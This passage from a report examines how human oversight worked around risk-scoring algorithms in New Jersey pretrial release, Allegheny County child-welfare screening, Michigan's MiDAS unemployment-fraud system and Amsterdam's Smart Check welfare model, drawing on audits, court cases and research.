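Selective labels affect the figures for high scorers most, because the framework recommends against releasing them. Unlike the Dane County trial, the audit does not compare hearings with and without a score, so it cannot show whether the PSA improves judges' decisions.

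### Why new charges rose and partly fell

The share of released defendants who faced a new indictable charge was just under 14 per cent for arrests in each of the reform's first three years. It rose to 20.3 per cent in 2020, stayed above 20 per cent for two more years, and fell to 17.6 per cent in 2023. New charges for the violent and other grave crimes covered by the No Early Release Act remained rare throughout, with a share between 0.7 and 1.1 per cent for arrests from 2021 to 2023.

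The New Jersey Courts attribute part of the rise to the pandemic, which stopped jury trials and left people on release for longer. The share of defendants whose cases ended within the follow-up period fell from 78 per cent in 2017 to 48 per cent in 2020. People who spend longer on release have more time to commit a crime. The auditors could correct for this by counting new charges within a fixed period, such as six months after release.

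Missing records make the comparison harder still. Expunged cases disappear from the judiciary's data. New laws expanded expungement from 2019, and people with expunged low-level complaints were generally less likely to be arrested again, so their removal makes the remaining defendants look riskier. The judiciary says it cannot measure the effect, but the loss may be considerable. The Supreme Court's *Mercedes* ruling put the number of defendants with warrants in 2017 at 44,319, while the judiciary's latest report puts it at 40,290. Different counting methods may account for some of the gap.

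The fall in 2023 is also uncertain. The number of defendants with warrants in the audit data dropped by 23 per cent that year, from 32,998 to 25,505, but the number of PSAs that staff prepared rose from 48,147 to 50,041. The two counts need not match, because staff can prepare more than one PSA for a defendant, as they did for Mercedes. It is still odd that they moved in opposite directions. People with warrants usually pose a higher risk than people with a summons, so a group with fewer of them should face fewer new charges even if nobody behaves differently. The report notes the fall in warrants but doesn't explain it.

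### Who is in jail

The report also includes a count of the people in county jails on one day each October. In 2012, before the reform, 12 per cent of them were there because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less. Since 2020 the share has never exceeded 1.2 per cent. This is strong evidence that the reform achieved one of its main aims, regardless of how accurate the PSA is.

In October 2024, 65 per cent of people in jail were there for first- or second-degree crimes, the two most serious categories. The proportion was 71 per cent among Black people in jail, 66 per cent among Hispanic people and 49 per cent among white people. Black residents made up 15 per cent of the state's population in 2020 but 56 per cent of its jail population in 2024. Their share of the jail population had been 54 per cent in 2012 and 60 per cent in 2021.

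The difference in charges could mean that Black defendants more often commit serious crimes, or that police and prosecutors charge them more severely for similar conduct. A count of charges cannot distinguish between these explanations, and any difference in charging carries over into the framework's recommendation. The disparity also exists before a judge sees the case. From 2020 to 2023, Black defendants received about 44 to 45 per cent of all complaints each year but 52 to 54 per cent of warrants.

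The size of the jail population is a less reliable measure of success. New Jersey Courts report that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell 28 per cent between December 2015 and June 2025. About three-quarters of that net fall had happened by the end of 2016, before the reform took effect, though courts and prosecutors may have begun to change their habits early. From 1 January 2017 to June 2025, the fall was 9 per cent.

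### Override rates and outside checks

The judiciary publishes how many defendants judges release at each level of monitoring and how many detention requests they grant. Its report for 2022 to 2024 and its statistics for the first half of 2025 do not show how often those decisions match the recommendation. The share of detention requests that judges grant cannot be used as an override rate, because prosecutors can ask for detention whatever pretrial staff recommend.

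The courts should be able to produce the figure, since the PSA is automated and judges must explain their departures. A table comparing recommendations with decisions, by county and charge, would show whether judges routinely reject the automatic recommendation for some gun charges. If they did, either the judges' decisions or the rule would need review. The rate of new charges among people released against a recommendation would help show which.

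The research organisation MDRC checked the reform from outside the courts. Its 2019 *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* compared outcomes after January 2017 with a forecast based on earlier trends. It found that police made fewer arrests for the least serious offences, more defendants were released without conditions, and people spent less time in jail in the month after arrest. The study measured the whole reform, including the near-abolition of money bail, so it cannot show how much the PSA contributed. MDRC's funding came from Arnold Ventures, the successor to the foundation that created the PSA, so MDRC was less independent of the tool than of the courts.

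California's Senate Bill 36, enacted in 2019, requires pretrial agencies that use a risk assessment tool to validate it at least every three years, test it for bias by race, ethnicity and gender, and make information about its scoring public. The state's Judicial Council must publish data on outcomes and possible bias. New Jersey's report has no comparable test of whether a given PSA score corresponds to the same risk for Black and white defendants.

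### The committee of 2023

The number of people on pretrial release in New Jersey grew from 30,000 to 46,000 in the three years to early 2023. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner reconvened the Joint Committee on Criminal Justice, whose 2014 report had led to the reform. Its members included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police chiefs and civil rights groups. They agreed that the system was better than cash bail and issued 31 recommendations in June 2023.

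New Jersey Courts' *Report of the Reconvened Joint Committee on Criminal Justice* focuses particularly on people whom police arrest repeatedly. More than 80 per cent of defendants arrested in 2021 with no pending charges completed their pretrial period without another arrest, compared with fewer than half of those with charges pending from two earlier arrests. The committee asked the legislature to require a recommendation to revoke release for such people, and to let judges treat that recommendation as enough to overcome the presumption of release. This would give repeat arrests the same weight as the listed gun crimes. The committee also wanted treatment for people who keep returning to court, more pretrial staff, and a way to reduce monitoring for defendants who had complied for six months. Many of the recommendations call for more training, according to New Jersey Courts' *Joint Committee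 Formed by Supreme Court Releases Recommendations* (2023).

The committee brought in critics of the system, but it relied on data from the office that runs it. Grant, who heads that office, also chaired the data analysis subcommittee. Some of the report's claims are more favourable than the judiciary's other figures support. It states that nearly all released defendants avoid a new charge, although a fifth of those arrested in 2020 faced a new indictable charge. It also credits the reform with a rise in court appearances from 92.7 per cent in 2014 to 97.1 per cent in 2020. The later audit partly attributes the 2020 figure to remote hearings, and gives rates of 89 to 91 per cent for the reform's first three years, which are lower than the 2014 rate if the two sources measured appearances in the same way.

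The committee asked for research using New Jersey data to make the PSA more accurate and reduce racial disparities. In its report for 2022 to 2024, the judiciary mentions the 31 recommendations but does not say which ones the state has carried out.

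## Allegheny County: child-welfare screeners who caught a faulty score

In the *Mercedes* case in New Jersey, a trial judge noticed a wrong entry in one defendant's score. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk tool at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Soon afterward, a software fault put wrong entries into many families' scores. Call screeners followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, although they may not have known about the fault.

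### From a phone call to a default

The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) receives about 15,000 calls of concern about children each year, according to its *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). State law requires it to investigate some of them, including allegations of physical and sexual abuse. For the rest, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, a call screener decides whether to send someone to investigate the family ("screening in") or dismiss the report ("screening out"). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) applies only to calls where the screener has this choice.

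Before 2016, screeners searched the family's government records by hand. In a review of research on such tools, Allegheny County DHS (2024) reports that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. If the risk levels came from the model, as seems likely, these figures show that screeners disagreed with the model but don't prove that they were wrong.

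For each child named in a call, the current model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about 5 per cent of past cases. The screener sees one result for the whole family, based on the child with the highest score. The county has changed the predicted outcome and the defaults since the first version.

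| | First version (2016) | Second version (2018) | Rules described in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Removal, or another call about the child | Removal | Removal |
| Default is to investigate | Removal score of 18 or more | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | 18 or more, with a child under 16 |
| Default is to dismiss | None | 10 or less, all children 12 or over | 12 or less, all children 7 or over |

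The county called the first default a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still approve a dismissal. Supervisors can overrule both of today's defaults and, according to the county, often do. When a default applies, the screener sees a label such as "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number. In the second version, about 24 per cent of calls fell under the high-risk default and 4 per cent under the low-risk one. Screeners had full discretion over the rest.

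The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so their decision to open a case or not is a partly independent check on the screener's decision. The same agency still makes both decisions.

### A fault in the live data

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the model with a family's records. Some returned zero instead of a count or a "yes", so a family with several earlier child-welfare contacts could appear to have none. The scores were usually correct or nearly correct, but some were far off.

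De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, since deliberately showing wrong scores to child-welfare staff would be unethical. The county had kept the scores that screeners saw, and the researchers recalculated what those scores should have been. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

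They first checked that screeners used the tool. Screeners still investigated about 45 per cent of calls, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as it has staff for, but their choice of calls changed. They investigated 71 per cent of the calls that should have carried the mandatory flag, up from 58 per cent before the tool.

The researchers then compared calls for which screeners saw similar scores. If screeners had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated these calls at the same rate whether the score was right or wrong.

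| What the screener saw | What the score should have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | All calls with the flag | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | No flag | 57% |

Investigators' decisions agreed with the screeners'. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others. Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high, and noticeably discounted them only at the top of the scale.

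The screeners added facts that had dropped out of the score, whereas many of the probation officers had counted the same facts twice. Screeners could hear the caller's account and open the same family records, which still showed the earlier contacts.

### Catching an error or ignoring the score

These results do not prove that screeners recognised the wrong scores as wrong. Among calls that deserved the mandatory flag, screeners investigated about the same share even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that screeners found the danger from other information. But screeners who hardly looked at the score and decided from the call and the records would have produced the same pattern.

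Later research makes this a serious possibility. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. The largest difference in Allegheny appeared at scores of 11 to 15, where indifference is most plausible. The evidence of deliberate correction is stronger for wrong mandatory flags, because screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss those calls.

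The researchers judged screeners against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, and investigators' findings exist only for the calls that screeners chose to investigate. The study is therefore good evidence that people can limit the damage from a broken input, but much weaker evidence on whether they were right to depart from correctly calculated scores.

All the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later, who have always had a score, would check the records as carefully. They also think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, though staff might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. The screeners appear to have worked around the fault in single cases without revealing it to the people who ran the system.

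### Racial gaps with and without overrides

Workers' departures from the tool's recommendations in Allegheny County seem to have narrowed a racial gap, whereas judges' departures in Kentucky accompanied a wider racial gap in release. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated from four years of screening decisions that following the tool alone would have led to Black children being investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The gap was 9 points when workers made the decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites the study as evidence that call screeners reduce the algorithm's bias. Cheng's team repeated the analysis with updated data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) and reached the same main conclusion.

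The tool never decided alone, so that comparison is with a hypothetical policy. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2023) instead compared screeners who had the tool with screeners before it existed. To separate the tool's effect from other changes in the same years, they used a comparison group of calls that the county must investigate by law. According to the county's review, the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk calls fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

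Both results can be true. Even if unaided screeners and the tool alone each produce a large gap, screeners who use the tool and sometimes reject its advice may produce a smaller one. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied only the first 17 months. They found that the gap narrowed only slightly, and saw no sign that screeners followed the mandatory flag more readily for one race than the other. The county groups Rittenhouse's study with "other independent studies", but her co-authors Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool.

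The strongest evidence on whether such a tool helps comes from Larimer County, Colorado, which uses a similar model. For *Better Together?* (2025), the economists Grimon and Mills decided at random when child-welfare workers could see the score. The February 2026 version, with a sample of 4,681, reports that access to the tool reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent and also reduced the unwarranted racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. They suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than rely on a stereotype.

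Randomisation rules out most of the alternative explanations that weaken before-and-after studies, and the trial measured hospital admissions, which the child-welfare agency does not decide. But workers made the decisions in both groups, so the trial supports giving them a score, not making the score binding. It also cannot show how Allegheny's staff would have done, since they work with different rules and different families.

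### Changing what the score predicts

The first version of the AFST combined two models. One predicted removal from home, and the other predicted whether someone would call again about a child whom the county had not investigated. If a child scored 12 on the first and 15 on the second, the screener saw 15. In Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the developers explain why the county dropped the second model:

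- A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which one parent kept calling the hotline.
- Racial disproportion is greatest at the stage when people make calls, so predicting more calls overrepresented Black children.
- Screeners increasingly thought that calls with high scores on this model did not merit investigation.
- The model added nothing to the removal model when the developers compared both with hospital records of injuries.

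Screeners working on single calls therefore supplied part of the case for changing the outcome the tool predicted. A screener could dismiss one call about a custody dispute, but only the county could stop the tool from giving such calls high scores. The rebuild also added the allegation as an input and removed public-benefit records because their format no longer matched the model's training data.

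The developers also found a mistake in their own earlier test. They had split some siblings between the data used to build the first model and the data used to check it, which made the check too easy, so the reported AUC of about 0.77 to 0.78 was too high. The second model had an AUC of 0.76 overall, with 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

Removal is a decision by the authorities, so a model could predict it well by learning whom they tend to treat harshly. To test this, the developers linked the scores to records from the area's main children's hospital. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk call as after other calls. For injuries classed as abusive, the odds were 1.46 times as high. The developers also tested cancer as a placebo, since maltreatment does not cause it, and found no strong relationship with the scores overall.

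Their detailed figures are less reassuring. Among children who were not Black, the ratio was 1.68 for cancer and 1.60 for abusive injury. Because these ratios are so similar, the score may partly reflect which families use the hospital more. The injury results still suggest that the score contains some information about children's safety, though less for Black children, whose ratio for abusive injury was 1.23.

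### Evaluators, critics and the county's replies

Allegheny County has invited far more outside scrutiny than most agencies. It commissioned an ethics review before launch, and Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) quotes the reviewers' view that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". It also hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the results.

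Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises the second phase of the department's evaluation, which compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The share of calls that screeners investigated rose by 2 percentage points, with fewer investigations of low-risk children and more of high-risk ones. Case openings after an investigation fell by 20 per cent, but they also fell by 18 per cent for calls the tool did not cover, so the county attributes the drop to other policies.

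The evaluators estimated that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent and that the gap in later removals disappeared. The county's summary marks neither result as statistically significant, unlike the fall in the gap in case openings. The later period also includes the first year of the pandemic. The county sees "striking alignment" with the studies by Rittenhouse and by Grimon and Mills, but its own evaluation is only suggestive on removals.

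The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation, audited the tool by reconstructing scores from data for 2010 to 2014. They asked whether the county could have built it differently. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) argue that the tool's designers made policy through their technical choices. The ACLU summarises the audit in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*.

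One such choice was to label a whole household by its highest-scoring child. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15 per cent of child records. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39 per cent chance that at least one scored that high (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share a family history, so the true chance is lower, but still above 15 per cent. The auditors estimated that this method would have labelled about 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of others.

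Another design choice was to use records from jails, juvenile probation and public behavioural health services. Private therapy does not appear in these data, but a parent can never remove a past stay in the county jail from the score. The auditors found other designs with smaller disparities and almost the same accuracy. They based their results on a reconstruction rather than on scores that screeners saw, and they examined the tool's recommendations before any override.

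According to the ACLU, the county and the tool's designers did not respond to requests for comment on the paper. The county has answered other critics. An older version of the Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists replies to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* and to a 2022 Associated Press investigation. In that investigation, the department's director, Erin Dalton, argued that nobody should have to make about 15,000 screening decisions a year with very imperfect information.

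The 2024 review defends the tool mainly by comparing it with screeners working without a tool. That comparison supports keeping a tool, but it does not answer the ACLU's criticism, because this tool could be better than none and still be worse than a design with the same accuracy and a smaller racial gap. To find out, the county would have to test alternative designs on recent calls and publish the results.

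People also disagree about who should take part in such choices. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's documents and lists the outside stakeholders named in an official evaluation of the launch. They include service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not parents the agency had investigated. The county also held six public meetings about the project. When researchers later spoke to 35 people, including parents, social workers and lawyers, many wanted affected families to have more say. The county's review calls the group's concerns about the tool apparently unjustified, partly because nobody had shown participants the evidence on racial gaps. But that evidence would not address their request for families to have a role in the decisions.

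HRDAG (2023) reports that the US Department of Justice, like the ACLU, was concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The federal inquiry was still open in July 2026 and had published no findings, according to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article by an advocacy group critical of such tools.

The county still uses the tool. The county's DHS website now describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, although the 2024 review describes a model that predicts removal by a judge. A supervisor who believes the website may hesitate to dismiss a call with a high score because she thinks the tool measures danger to the child directly.

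### Using overrides as an alarm

De-Arteaga and colleagues found the pattern in screeners' decisions after the fact, but a county that watched for it could have found it sooner. In an invented example, a hotline gets 400 calls a month with displayed scores from 11 to 15. Screeners normally investigate 30 per cent of these calls, and investigators open a case in 15 per cent of those investigations. Then a fault lowers the scores of 40 calls that belong in a higher band. As in the Allegheny data, screeners investigate 60 per cent of the 40 calls, and investigators open a case in half of those investigations.

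| Calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15 | Normal month | Month with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 400 | 400 |
| Investigated | 120 | 132 |
| Cases opened | 18 | 28 |

The rise in opened cases is stronger evidence of a fault than the rise in investigations, because chance alone would produce it in only one or two months in a hundred, compared with about one in ten for investigations. It is also a useful warning because investigators do not see the score, so a wrong score cannot influence what they find. A manager would still need a period without the fault for comparison, which is hard to find if the fault has been there since the launch.

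Counting formal overrides would miss this pattern, because scores of 11 to 15 have no default unless all the children are older and the score is near the bottom of that range. Since the second version, supervisors have had to justify overrides of the high-risk default in writing, but screeners who investigate a family with a middling score are using ordinary discretion. To see the pattern, the county would need to monitor decisions at every score, including those that aren't overrides.

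To trace an unusual pattern to its cause, an auditor needs several records of each call:

- the score and any label that the screener saw
- the input values that the model used at that moment, and the version of the model
- the decision, and the reason for it if the screener or supervisor rejected the tool's advice
- what happened later, including new calls about families whom the county did not investigate

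The first two are easy to lose. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the faulty scores afterwards, and they could make their comparison only because the county had stored the scores it displayed. If an agency keeps only the family's current, corrected records and recalculates the score from them, the screeners' old decisions will look like unexplained disagreement with a sound tool.

The reasons screeners give for overriding a score also help to distinguish a fault from a policy dispute. In Wildeman's transcripts, caseworkers said they departed from the algorithm because it relied too much on history and lacked context. If screeners write that the score ignores a family's earlier contacts, someone should check the inputs. If they write that it gives those contacts too much weight, the developers can test a different weighting, and the county may have to decide how long a family's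 past should count.

Such reports help only if staff expect someone to act on them. Kawakami and colleagues published interviews with screeners in 2022, which the county's own review summarises. Some screeners felt pressure to follow the score and thought managers discounted their feedback. They did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly altered details to find out. Parents know best whether a record about them is wrong, but the ACLU notes that many do not know the tool exists.

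## Michigan and Amsterdam: two welfare-fraud systems judged as a whole

In Allegheny County, a screener could check the faulty score before it affected a family, but Michigan's unemployment agency made many of its decisions without such a check. From October 2013 to August 2015, its software accused people of benefit fraud, in more than 20,000 cases without any employee's involvement. Amsterdam began work in 2019 on a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and stopped it in 2023 after a trial of a few months. Officials in both places eventually judged the system by its results over many cases, but Michigan did so only after the agency had taken people's money.

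### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, its design allowed it to operate without human oversight.

Many of the false accusations came from averaging wages. Claimants report their earnings by the week, but the agency had employers' figures by the quarter and spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the last three. She truthfully reports no earnings for those three weeks, but her average for the quarter is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each.

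A phone call to her or her employer would have cleared this up. Instead, according to a class action described by the Associated Press (2017), the software sent questions to claimants' online accounts and made its finding when they did not respond. Many never saw the questions, since someone who had gone back to work had little reason to log in.

State records that the Detroit Free Press obtained also indicate a major problem with importing data into MiDAS, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Nobody looked at a second source in the automatic cases, whereas Allegheny's screeners did.

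The state seized tax refunds and wages, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars.

### Errors with and without staff

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state checked findings that MiDAS had made alone and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that MiDAS had flagged but in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for about half of them.

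| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

Both figures are shares of accusations that the agency later withdrew. They don't measure how much fraud the system missed, because the reviews started from the accusations.

The reviews can't show whether staff halved the error rate, because they covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud and left out any flag that an employee had dismissed. Suppose the flags that reached staff were as poor as the rest, so that 93 people in every 100 were innocent. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 47.5 per cent, staff would have had to clear about 87 of the 93, leaving 6 innocent people alongside the 7 guilty ones. Alternatively, the agency may have sent staff better flags, about half of them sound, and the staff may have cleared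 nobody. The reversal rate is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require knowing how many flags the staff dismissed.

Even when an employee had handled the case, almost half of the findings were wrong. Averaged wages played a part in 72 per cent of the reversals, or roughly 4,950 cases. If the agency had never made those accusations, about 1,920 of the remaining 9,500 findings (20 per cent) would have been wrong. Some of the 4,950 may have had other faults too, so the improvement might have been smaller. Still, a rule against accusing anyone on the basis of averaged wages would have prevented many wrong findings, and only people with power over the whole system could make that rule.

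"Some staff involvement" could mean anything from deciding the case to entering a record, so 47.5 per cent does not measure careful oversight of individual cases. But even a careful employee who saw an averaged wage and an unanswered questionnaire would have had little better evidence than the software. Since August 2015 only trained staff have made fraud findings. The interim figure suggests that they also needed better evidence.

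### Appeals and lawsuits

Accused claimants could appeal to an administrative judge, the kind of case-level remedy that the Supreme Court protected in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in February 2016 that judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals. But FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of benefit appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

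A second audit in April 2016 found that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014, so many could not appeal in time. This is an example of Jerry Mashaw's objection to relying on hearings, which is that they protect only the people who ask for them.

The appeals could still have warned managers that the system was failing. Judges rejected 92 per cent of the fraud findings they heard, close to the 93 per cent error rate that the later review found. Appeals normally overstate an error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but a manager who saw nine in ten appealed findings fail would have had ample reason to check a random sample of the others. The judges themselves could only cancel individual findings, not switch off the software that was producing more.

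The agency itself ended automatic findings in August 2015 but kept collecting money on the old ones. In January 2017 a federal judge, Robert Cleland, ordered it to stop collecting from anyone accused in the nearly two-year period until staff had reviewed and confirmed that person's case. His order covered the whole group but required case-level review. The same month, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced in *Michigan UIA to improve customer service* (2017) that the unemployment agency's director was moving to another post, and it acknowledged problems with how the unemployment agency had used MiDAS data. The Talent Investment Agency later reported that it had completed its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million.

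Compensation took much longer. The class action, filed in state court in 2015, reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In July 2022 the court ruled that people falsely accused could sue the state for damages. That October the two sides agreed on $20 million, subject to approval by the state's Court of Claims, according to The Detroit News' *Michigan to settle 2015 UIA false fraud case for $20M* (2022). A class action pools cases much as an audit does, and this one won a settlement for people who would never have sued alone.

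MiDAS stayed in use after all of this. The state chose a contractor for its replacement in November 2022, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still waiting for the new system more than a year later and complained that it could not change its systems quickly. Such delays seriously limit system-level oversight, because an agency may have to keep running software after it knows what is wrong with it.

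Michigan later had a different problem, a backlog of unpaid claims. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news service of the free-market Mackinac Center, an audit of fraud investigations from 2020 to 2022 found that the agency had not paid the claims in nearly 80 per cent of about 800,000 cases open in December 2022. Criminals tried to defraud the agency during the pandemic, so some of these claims deserved to wait, but honest claimants in the backlog also went unpaid, though no one had accused them of anything.

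### Amsterdam's model and the steps before launch

In one recent Dutch scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. An algorithm had helped choose the suspects, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use an algorithm to look for welfare fraud fairly, and it gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw unusual access. Their joint investigation appears as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

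When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks doubtful enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworker's decision. It used 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, to score each applicant, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

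The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's public entry for Smart Check, describes how one employee checked whether a flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff also received training and written instructions against trusting the model too much. The city therefore had three case-level checks in addition to the audits that eventually ended the project.

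Several bodies, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the plan. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as valuable input on the design but omits its main advice, which was to end the experiment.

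### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so caseworkers' habits, including any prejudice, could pass into the scores. To look for bias, it ran the first version on recent applications, and investigators re-examined the people it flagged, with no consequences for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out how the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Per 1,000 people in each group, the results were:

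| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, since flags against them were more often wrong, but harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other measures. In these data, investigators had found problems more often among non-Dutch applicants, and when groups differ in this way, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on every measure.

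Amsterdam chose to compare groups by the share of each whole group that the model flags wrongly, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Michigan's 93 per cent figure is the share of accusations that were wrong, whereas Amsterdam's measure also depends on how many people the model flags.

To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had contained a problem and more weight to those whose files had been clean, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap almost vanished, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

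Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened the gap. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. An audit finds disparities only between the groups that auditors choose to compare. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that bias would be hard to detect in smaller groups, such as migrant women in particular postcodes.

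### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the old process had, and its flags were no more likely to uncover a problem. The bias also returned in the opposite direction: women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

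Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with, so a model trained on those cases would flag too many people. Raising the cutoff could have fixed that, but not necessarily the bias, whose cause nobody has established.

Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, chance would be a poor explanation. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22 per cent gap. Either way, a gap that changes direction between two tests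 is a weak basis for predicting the result of a third.

The sources disagree about whether the pilot had a proper comparison. MIT Technology Review reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the evidence comparing the model with caseworkers comes from earlier data on different applicants.

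The project's managers wanted about 12 more months to test and adjust the model. But in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with such bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

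Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly marks the system as out of use. But it still lists as advantages that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do and is better at picking out doubtful applications. Those were hopes from before the pilot, and the register doesn't show that the results contradicted them.

### When the checks came and what they could see

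| | Michigan | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| First broad test of wrong flags | 2016, after almost two years of automatic findings | 2022, before any flag had consequences |
| Scale by then | 53,633 flagged cases | None live; nearly 1,600 in the later pilot |
| Who ordered a stop | The agency, for new automatic findings; a federal judge, for collection | The official in charge of social affairs |
| What remained | MiDAS, with staff making fraud findings | Caseworkers |

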